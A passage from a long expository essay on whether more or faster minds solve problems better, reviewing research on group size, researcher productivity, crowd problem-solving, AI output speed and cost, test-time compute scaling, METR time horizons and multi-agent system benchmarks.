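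Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved their tools more often, and were more likely to keep making both kinds of tool. Small groups often gave up on nets and then couldn't recover the method. This is good evidence that group size itself can cause a skill to survive or disappear. But as *Complexity and technological evolution* points out, this evidence concerns whether people keep a complex technology they were given, not whether they develop more complex ones.

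Other experimenters found similar effects with knots and jigsaw puzzles, but a trial with paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes improved over successive generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four. People with several planes to study had better designs available but failed to use them, possibly because comparing several designs overloaded their memory. Those who studied one plane improved about as much as people who practised alone, so even their progress may have owed little to earlier planes.

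### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the rate of progress in various industries by the number of researchers producing it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole American economy, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making growth any faster.

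They calculated the number of "effective" researchers by dividing research budgets by the wages of skilled workers, so the 18-fold rise includes more equipment as well as more people. The result also depends on how constant progress is defined. In *Should-Read*, a note from the American think tank Equitable Growth, an economist asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Under that benchmark, a doubling from 2,000 components to 4,000 counts the same as one from two billion to four billion. By the number of components added, today's researchers are far more productive than their predecessors.

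If we accept the benchmark, there are two quite different reasons why output per researcher could fall. Earlier researchers may have made the easy discoveries, which leaves harder ones to those who come later. Or people who work at the same time may duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. Economists often combine the two in one equation:

$$\text{growth rate of technology}=c\,N^{a}A^{-b}$$

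Here *N* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. The number *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The *parallelisation exponent*, *a*, is the power to which the number of workers is raised to get their effective labour. It equals 1 if working in parallel wastes nothing.

Since chip technology kept improving at about the same rate, the 18-fold rise in researchers must have been just enough to offset the increase in difficulty. The size of that increase and the effect of suddenly adding more researchers both depend on *a*.

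| Parallelisation exponent (*a*) | How much harder chip progress became | First effect of 100x more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 100x faster |
| 0.75 | 8.7 times | 32x faster |
| 0.5 | 4.2 times | 10x faster |
| 0 | no harder | no faster |

Each row fits the record of Moore's law equally well. The number of researchers and the level of technology rose together, so the trends alone can't show which one lowered output per researcher. Telling them apart would require a field whose workforce changed suddenly while its problems stayed the same.

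Researchers do duplicate each other's work. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and in 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. But we can't work out from a list of famous cases what share of all research is duplicated. Kremer cites Simon Kuznets's argument for an opposing effect, that a larger population allows more contact between researchers and finer specialisation, which could push *a* above 1. In Kremer's own rough estimates for the very long run, research output rose at least in proportion to population, though he warned against trusting them too far.

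Copies of one mind, which tend to have the same ideas, might duplicate even more unless they told each other what they were trying.

### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones suggested a third reason, that each generation of researchers has to learn more before it reaches the frontier. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, and those who choose a narrower field need colleagues who know the rest.

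American patents show all the signs he expected. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, inventors became less likely to move between fields, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. At that rate, a team more than doubles in size over fifty years. Other changes, such as cheaper communication or more expensive equipment, could also have enlarged teams, but they don't obviously explain why inventors start later.

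If output per researcher falls because the remaining ideas are hard in themselves, digital researchers will face the same decline. But if Jones's explanation is right and it falls because every new person has to spend twenty-five years learning, copying a trained specialist or speeding up a student would avoid most of that delay. We can't tell from history how much of the decline would disappear, because every past researcher learned at human speed and eventually died.

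### What large teams produce

Larger teams may also do different work from small ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each according to how later authors cited it. Some cite a paper without citing anything in its list of references, as if it had made the earlier work unnecessary. Others cite the paper along with its sources. The score is

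$$D=\frac{n_1-n_2}{n_1+n_2+n_3}$$

where *n*₁ counts later works of the first kind, *n*₂ counts those of the second, and *n*₃ counts works that cite only the sources. It runs from 1 for a paper that entirely displaces its sources to −1 for one that entirely builds on them.

Scores fell steadily as teams grew, even when the same person worked in teams of different sizes. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because original people prefer small teams. But the kind of project may still determine the team's size, since a bold idea may need only two people to write it down, while a project that obviously needs fifty may be one that everybody already understands. Large teams may also cite more sources, which would lower their scores.

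Work with a low score can still be important. One paper with a strongly negative score reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier, and it led to a Nobel Prize. Still, the pattern suggests that large groups are best at reaching goals someone has already described, which fits the earlier worry that a crowd of copies would be better at carrying out a plan than at questioning it.

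### Kasparov versus the World

Two famous attempts to have a crowd work on one hard problem left public records of who had the important ideas, which statistics on teams can't show.

In June 1999, Kasparov, still world champion, began an online chess game against anyone who wanted to play. Each side had a day per move. Four young players hired by Microsoft recommended moves, and the World team played whichever move won the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and called it the greatest game in the history of chess.

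Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, did much of the decisive thinking. On the tenth move she proposed a new idea that gave the World a good position. She then collected suggestions from a discussion board and a group of strong players in St Petersburg, and organised them into a single tree of continuations. The World played every move she recommended from the tenth to the fiftieth. On the fifty-first the voters chose a different move, and one of them later claimed to have cast false votes. On the fifty-eighth her analysis didn't reach the website in time, and the World chose a move that lost quickly, though its position was probably already lost.

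The World therefore played well when most voters followed one person who had checked everyone's ideas. Majority voting added little by itself. In 1996, an online crowd that could vote but had no comparable way to share analysis lost to Anatoly Karpov fairly easily.

Krush was several hundred rating points below Kasparov and would have had little chance against him in an ordinary game, so the crowd's analysis probably raised her level of play a good deal. But she also had a day for each move and help from chess computers, either of which could account for part of the improvement. Kasparov later acknowledged that he had read the World's discussion board during the game, an advantage he would not have had against copies planning on a private network.

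### The first Polymath project

In February 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns a version of noughts and crosses on a board three cells wide in each of many dimensions. Anyone who fills a fixed share of the cells, however small, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. The only known proof, from 1991, was indirect and used advanced tools from another field.

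Gowers asked people to post single ideas as soon as they had them, instead of going away to work them out. After 37 days he announced the problem was probably solved. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, and the group had also found a way to extend the result to wider boards. Gowers compared the process to driving a car, and ordinary research to pushing one. The group published the work under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

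Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, led the discussion. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur found in *The Polymath Project* (2011) that a small share of the participants wrote most of the material, but almost everyone contributed something influential. A comment survived if somebody else could use it, and there was no voting. The leaders wrote regular summaries so that newcomers didn't have to read everything.

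This is a better example than the chess game of people combining their thinking, but the group was 27 people, most of them experts, rather than a crowd. There is also no nominal group to compare it with. Gowers might have found the proof alone in a year or two, in which case the others only saved him time.

The division of labour is clearer in a later Polymath project, where individuals supplied the new methods and the group was very good at getting the most out of them. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, after years of solitary work, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other, the first such limit anyone had proved. A Polymath group reduced the figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then cut it to 600 with a different method he had developed on his own, and the group used his method to reach 246.

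### From gradual growth to a sudden increase

The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over more than four decades. A laboratory that ran 17 digital copies alongside each of its researchers could match that increase in a day. The historical increase came with new buildings and instruments, and each cohort learned from the last and moved into fields that hadn't existed. A sudden increase would put all the new minds to work on today's problems with today's equipment, so more of them would get in each other's way. The parallelisation exponent is therefore probably lower for the first year than over a century.

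Historical populations were also far more varied than a set of copies would be, so their record may overstate what the copies would add.

The historical record contains almost no evidence about speed, because no population has ever thought faster than another. In Kremer's simplest model, having ten times as many people is equivalent to having people who think ten times as fast, since both supply ten times as many years of inventing per calendar year. The two have very different effects in Henrich's model. For his skill with *α*/*β* = 7, raising the number of learners from one million to ten million increases the gain per generation by about 31%. If the original million lived and learned ten times as fast, they would go through ten generations in the time of one and gain ten times as much. In a population below the critical size, the same speed-up would only make people lose the skill ten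 times sooner.

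## Experiments on single AI systems that think longer or faster

Unlike a psychologist studying a person, the owner of an AI model can run the same mind faster, or have it think a hundred times longer about the same question, and change nothing else. The results are easy to misread because people often confuse three quantities. A model's output speed is how quickly it produces text, and raising it is a speed-up in the strict sense. The amount a model writes to itself before answering is closer to subjective time. The length of the tasks it can finish measures ability, and a slow model could score well on it.

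### How fast models write

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's frontier model, had a standard speed of 68.2 tokens a second. Anthropic also sold a fast mode that ran about 2.5 times faster.

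Specialised chips increase speed further. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a coding model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras announcement from August, claims up to 750 tokens a second for a larger OpenAI model.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 20 |
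| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 300 |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell faster AI. Codex-Spark is also a smaller version of another model, so it isn't the same mind running faster. Er says that Sol Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, which would mean that Fable 5 also runs at about 68 tokens a second.

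Speaking speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. A chess master sees a good move in seconds without putting anything into words, while a model may write thousands of tokens to reach the same move, so comparing a model's output with human speech can overstate the model's speed. It can also understate it, because people write more slowly than they talk. At 68 tokens a second, a model writes a 3,000-word report in about a minute, which is about 480 times faster than someone who takes an eight-hour day. Models also read far faster than they write, and they can run day and night.

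Whole tasks make a better comparison. According to *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person an hour. Writing one million tokens at 68 a second would take about four hours. The real time is shorter, because the count normally includes everything the model reads. Still, a model that writes 20 times faster than people talk may finish a task only a few times faster than a person, or no faster.

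Faster writing also shortens only part of a job. OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding up the time spent writing, reading, running tools and sending data over the network. If a ten-minute job consists of six minutes of writing and four minutes of software tests, a model that writes 2.5 times faster gives an overall speed-up of less than 1.6 times, by Amdahl's law.

### The price of speed

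To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's billions of parameters from memory. This takes nearly as long for one user as for fifty, so operators serve users in batches and split the cost among them. Smaller batches give each user faster text, but each user pays for a larger share of the machine. If a machine costs one cent a second, a million tokens cost $2 when it serves 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, and $4 when it serves 20 users at 125 tokens a second each.

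The actual premium has been larger. Willison (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 normally cost $25 per million output tokens, and $150 in fast mode, which ran 2.5 times faster. An hour of continuous writing therefore cost about $6 at standard speed and $92 in fast mode. A customer could have run fifteen ordinary instances for the price of one fast one.

That comparison uses prices, which include profit and have since fallen. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40 per million output tokens for the newer Opus 5.5, and Anthropic charges $80 for Fable 5.2. Both still run at most 2.5 times as fast as normal. But at the February prices, running more copies was by far the cheaper way to buy more thinking, provided the work could be divided.

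### How accuracy grows with thinking

*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI published a well-known early chart of its effect on o1, a 2024 model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts that about 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, so outsiders can read off only relative amounts of compute.

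In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested how far such gains continue. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual and let each model submit answers repeatedly. The table's last column divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Test | Token budget per attempt | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
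|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench seem to have improved little only because the budget barely rose. HealthBench is the real exception, since using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

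Many of these curves are roughly logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. We should expect this if some problems need far more work than others. Suppose a fifth of the problems on a test need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, another fifth between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on up to 100 million. Each tenfold increase then lets the system solve another fifth of the problems.

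AISI has direct evidence for this explanation. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the smallest number of tokens with which any model succeeded rose with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long takes about five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour's, suggest a steeper rise.)

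A logarithmic curve looks like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that such charts can be highly misleading. In the example, the last fifth of the test costs ten times as much per problem as the fifth before it. The same arithmetic applies to time, so a mind that runs 100 times faster can take two more tenfold steps up the curve by the same deadline. Those steps can add anything from 60 points on the AIME to almost nothing on HealthBench.

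### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use a large amount of computation on one long chain of thought or on many separate attempts. Separate attempts help if they differ and there is a way to recognise the right answer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives two examples in a review of capability metrics. The programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. In a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. But where no program could check the answers, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

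McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of dividing a fixed budget. Separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, and least with tasks like software repair, where an agent builds on its earlier work and each new attempt starts from scratch.

A long attempt also lets a model learn from its failures, if it is told about them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the experimenters told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Some of that difference arose because the model could keep guessing until it was told it was right, which nobody can do on a real research problem.

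Longer thinking can also make answers worse. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any submission in an attempt was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The researchers also cite two 2025 studies, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, in which longer runs lowered performance.

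A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each further round of thought corrects a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *d*. After many rounds, accuracy settles at

$$\frac{c}{c+d}$$

With *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, accuracy settles at 67%. A model that starts at 50% improves towards that level, while one that starts at 80% gets worse until it nears it, and thinking for longer doesn't change this limit. A fast mind would have the same problem unless it could tell which of its conclusions to keep.

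### People and machines on the same budget

Few experimenters have given people and AI agents the same tasks under several time limits. METR did this in 2024 with human experts and RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The agents did better when time was short, and the experts did better when it was long. Those agents are long out of date, so the exact time limit at which the experts overtook them no longer matters much, but the experts clearly gained more from extra time than the agents did.

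METR (2026) proposed a version of this comparison that uses money instead of time. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person with the same money would do equally well. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500.

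METR then had six models work alone on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to improve the record, but their gains vanished when METR measured again. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

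Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run has already found most of them. The runs fit this explanation quite well. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to adopt.

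These figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments took up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of it. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test the newest models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5. The contest also measures only agents working alone, but a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

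### Time horizons measure difficulty

METR is best known for another measure, the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then found how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

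where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because at *t* = *h* it succeeds half the time. If *k* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

Both *t* and *h* measure how long tasks take humans. A model with an eight-hour horizon might take twenty minutes or three days to finish a task that takes a human eight hours, and running it in fast mode wouldn't change its horizon. Time horizons therefore don't measure speed-up, though people often take "eight hours" to mean how long the machine can keep working.

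Horizons depend on how much a model is allowed to think. AISI estimates that on its short cybersecurity tasks, a twentyfold increase in token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raises the leading models' 80% horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

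METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. But *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether every kind of difficulty can be measured in hours. Discovering the laws of electromagnetism took people a long time, but it isn't obviously difficult in the same way as a very long programming job. If it isn't, even a model with a horizon of many years might be unable to make such a discovery.

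### Did recent models buy their gains with longer thinking?

Toby Ord argues in his series that most of the recent gains in AI reasoning came from using more compute each time a model runs. He thinks this lets models think for longer without making each step much cleverer. If he is right, recent progress is a large-scale demonstration of what extra thinking does for minds of roughly constant quality.

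Ord also worries about cost. Developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over all their users, but someone has to pay for test-time compute on every task. He thinks developers can't avoid this recurring cost by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times more of this training raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. Since each tenfold increase in training adds about half as much, matching the test-time gain would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more training.

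Epoch AI replied that this rests on a few points from charts without numbered axes, and that training methods have probably improved since. Its stronger objection is that costs fall quickly. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a task that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this decline, since small, cheap models do unusually well on them.

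Epoch AI also credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that we should compare these costs with the cost of human work. Suppose an agent costs $10 on a task that takes a $100-an-hour person one hour, and $80 on a task that takes eight hours. Its cost has risen eightfold, but it is still a tenth of the person's, and the agent uses more tokens because the job is bigger. If the longer task cost the agent $1,600, twice the person's wage, the extra success would have come from using much more compute, and adding even more would soon stop being worthwhile.

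AISI's data look more like the cheap case, since the tokens for a successful run rise no faster than human time. But the data include only the cheapest successes among all the models tested, and they leave out every task that no model solved. The NanoGPT runs look more like the expensive case, since they gained quickly at first and very little from the later thousands of dollars. Ord himself calls the cost trend in METR's data noisy and the evidence for it weak. Epoch AI seems to have the better argument about whether the expense will last, though it agrees with Ord that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from models making good use of longer chains of thought.

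### New problems or fewer mistakes

In Vinge's example, a dog's mind running at high speed would never reach a human insight, because extra time can't help a mind with an idea outside its range. These experiments give some evidence on whether AI models have such a limit, or whether a fixed model can keep solving new problems by thinking for longer.

More thinking lets a model finish tasks it can't finish with less. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But a model can't complete 32 steps if its budget runs out after ten, so these tasks may have needed a lot of serial work and no ideas that the model lacked.

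There are also signs that thinking longer helps only up to a limit, which depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Newer generations also solved more problems on every test where the researchers compared them, counting a problem only if a model solved it in at least two of five attempts. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on a graduate-level science test, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a larger one that used 111,300. Past some point, more tokens didn't improve the smaller model's results. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has given models abilities they couldn't have reached before with any amount of test-time compute.

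A flat curve can't prove that the chance of success is zero, though. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail five times in a row about 95% of the time. It would then seem incapable, like the dog, when it was only slow, and a large enough speed-up might still let it solve the problem.

Nearly all these tests also use problems that people have already solved, so they can't show whether more thinking would lead to an idea that no person has had. METR's review mentions one exception, the Erdős unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture about the problem, and OpenAI then plotted a model's chance of solving it against test-time compute. But a company naturally publishes such a curve for a problem its model has solved, and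 we don't know for how many other open problems the chance would stay at zero however much compute the model used.

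## Experiments on groups of AI agents

In human groups, the effect of working together is hard to separate from the differences between members. Researchers can start every AI agent in a group from the same model, so any gain over a single agent must come from extra computation or from how the agents work together.

### How a multi-agent system works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses the next action. A multi-agent system runs several agents that send each other text. Each agent has its own context, which is the text it can see, so it can't use another agent's findings until it receives them.

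*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with four designs for a group of agents. Suppose a bank wants to know whether to lend to a shipping company. In a *centralised* system, one agent, the orchestrator, sends one subagent to read the accounts, a second to search the news and a third to study fuel prices, then combines their reports. In a *decentralised* system, no agent is in charge, and the agents read one another's findings and argue for several rounds until they agree. A *hybrid* system has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents talk to each other. In an *independent* system, the agents work separately, and a final step puts their answers together.

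The single agent's one clear advantage is that it sees everything. If a footnote in the accounts explains an odd news story, an agent that has read both may notice, but an orchestrator will notice only if the subagent that read the accounts reported the footnote.

Designers usually create specialists by prompting. They tell one instance that it is a sceptical auditor and another that it is a shipping analyst, which changes each instance's focus but not its knowledge. Training a separate model for each job would be closer to how people specialise. Training a team together doesn't necessarily produce separate models, though. In an experiment in *AgentJet* (2026), language-model agents learned to play Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity from the rest. The agents received a reward when their side won and learned tactics such as misdirection, but all the trained players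 shared one model.

### The same total computation

Four agents that each write 10,000 tokens use about four times as much computation as one agent that writes 10,000. If the four do better, the extra computation may be the whole reason. The fair comparison is therefore with a single agent that uses the same total computation by writing 40,000 tokens.

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela made this comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). Their questions required combining several facts, such as finding out who wrote a book and then where that writer was born. They tested five group designs, including debate and splitting the question into parts, on models from three families. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well as the groups or better, except when they made it harder for the single agent to use its context. They concluded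 that extra computation and differences in handling context explain many of the gains others had reported for groups. Such questions are hard for groups, however, because each fact may be needed to find the next.

Comparing a team with a nominal group, the same number of agents working separately, is still useful for finding out whether communication helps. *s³* (2026) uses a demanding version of this comparison, in which teams of four search for an exit and are rewarded in training for the team's success. The solo-trained copies practise on the same problems for the same number of runs, but each is rewarded only for its own success. In the test, the copies search separately, with the same allowance per agent, and count as successful if any of them gets out. A team that beats them must have gained something from communicating, such as a warning about a dead end.

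Comparing a group with a single agent that uses the same amount of computation is a fair test of whether organisation adds anything, but it leaves out time. At 68 tokens a second, one agent needs about 41 hours to write 10 million tokens, while a hundred agents could write them between them in 25 minutes. A group might therefore be the only way to meet a deadline, even if its results are no better than the single agent's.

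The time saved depends on how well the directing model divides the work. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct subagents, measures *parallelism gain*, the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it takes in parallel. If three subagents work for 10, 10 and 40 minutes, the gain is only 1.5, because the work takes as long as the slowest subagent. Some models ran many more subagents at once than others, but extra subagents don't help much if they repeat each other's work.

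### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, in groups of up to four agents. The table shows the average share of tasks completed. The lowest figures for the first three tests are approximate.

| Test | One agent | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
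| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

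The groups' scores ranged from 81% higher than the single agent's on financial analysis to 70% lower on planning. Averaged over all the tests and designs, groups did 0.3% worse.

The logs show why finance and planning differ so much. To assess a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, and examined neither in much depth. A group could send one agent to the news, another to the filings and a third to the effects on operations, and none had to wait for the others.

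Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone on the grid, and craft the wall. The orchestrator gave one agent the recipe and had another check the group's materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. One agent could have finished the job in three turns, but the group spent its effort on messages about it.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. They suggest that there is then less room to improve, while coordination takes as much effort as before. This makes sense, but with only six tests, the effect of the single agent's success rate is hard to separate from that of the kind of task. On WorkBench, the single agent scored well above 45%, and the best groups still did slightly better. The statistical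 model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best design in 87% of cases not used to fit it.

The groups and the single agent didn't use equal amounts of computation either. Kim and colleagues limited the total number of reasoning steps and gave the single agent more steps to make up for working alone, but they report that the groups still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. The losses in planning are more convincing, because the groups did worse despite using more tokens.

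### How errors spread

The best-known figures in the paper are for *error amplification*, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures create. The figures are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised groups. They do not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes.

For wrong results, Kim and colleagues use a simpler ratio, the share of tasks the group fails divided by the share the single agent fails. Independent groups completed 37.0% of all tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio is

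$$\frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466}\approx 1.2$$

The ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3 across the designs. The larger figures were also weak predictors of performance once the statistical model included other measures of coordination.

The ranking is still what one would expect. An orchestrator can reject a bad report before it reaches the final answer. In the independent design, the final step joins the agents' outputs without checking or comparing them. This makes the design a poor version of a nominal group, in which someone recognises the best answer, and probably explains much of why independent agents came last on five of the six tests.

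### Finding the right number

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight while keeping the model the same. Prompts gave each agent a personality, a set of beliefs and an area of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer.

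With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. On abstract algebra, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters only got worse as the group grew. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the agents answered three times. The difference between two agents and four is therefore 31 correct answers against 37 out of 51, which could easily be chance. The pattern across several subjects is better evidence than the result for any one subject.

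More agents also make the conversation longer, and language models can lose track of long texts. To test whether this explained the decline, the researchers padded the shorter conversations with neutral text until all were the same length. Performance still rose and then fell as agents were added. They also tried another design, in which agents debated in no fixed order. Its score on abstract algebra reached 75% with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six.

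In the logs of a philosophy question, groups of two or three agents stayed on the subject, and one of the agents reasoned correctly. With four or five, the agents began to apologise and praise each other, and some introduced a mistaken interpretation, which may explain why accuracy fell. With eight, accuracy partly recovered, apparently because so many agents repeated the usual answer that it outweighed the mistakes.

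This design also gets expensive quickly. If *n* agents speak in turn for *T* rounds and each reads all earlier messages, the total number of messages they read is

$$\frac{nT(nT-1)}{2}$$

Over three rounds, two agents read 15 messages in total, four read 66 and eight read 276. Despite this extra computation, the groups did far worse on AIME 2025 problems than one instance reasoning step by step. Li and colleagues attribute this to fragmentation, because each agent continues a line of thought that another agent began and none keeps track of the whole argument.

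### From ten agents to twenty

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent has two tasks at any time, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, send a copy of one it has, or submit a finished task. Every agent is told to maximise the group's total revenue, and a public list shows who holds what. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

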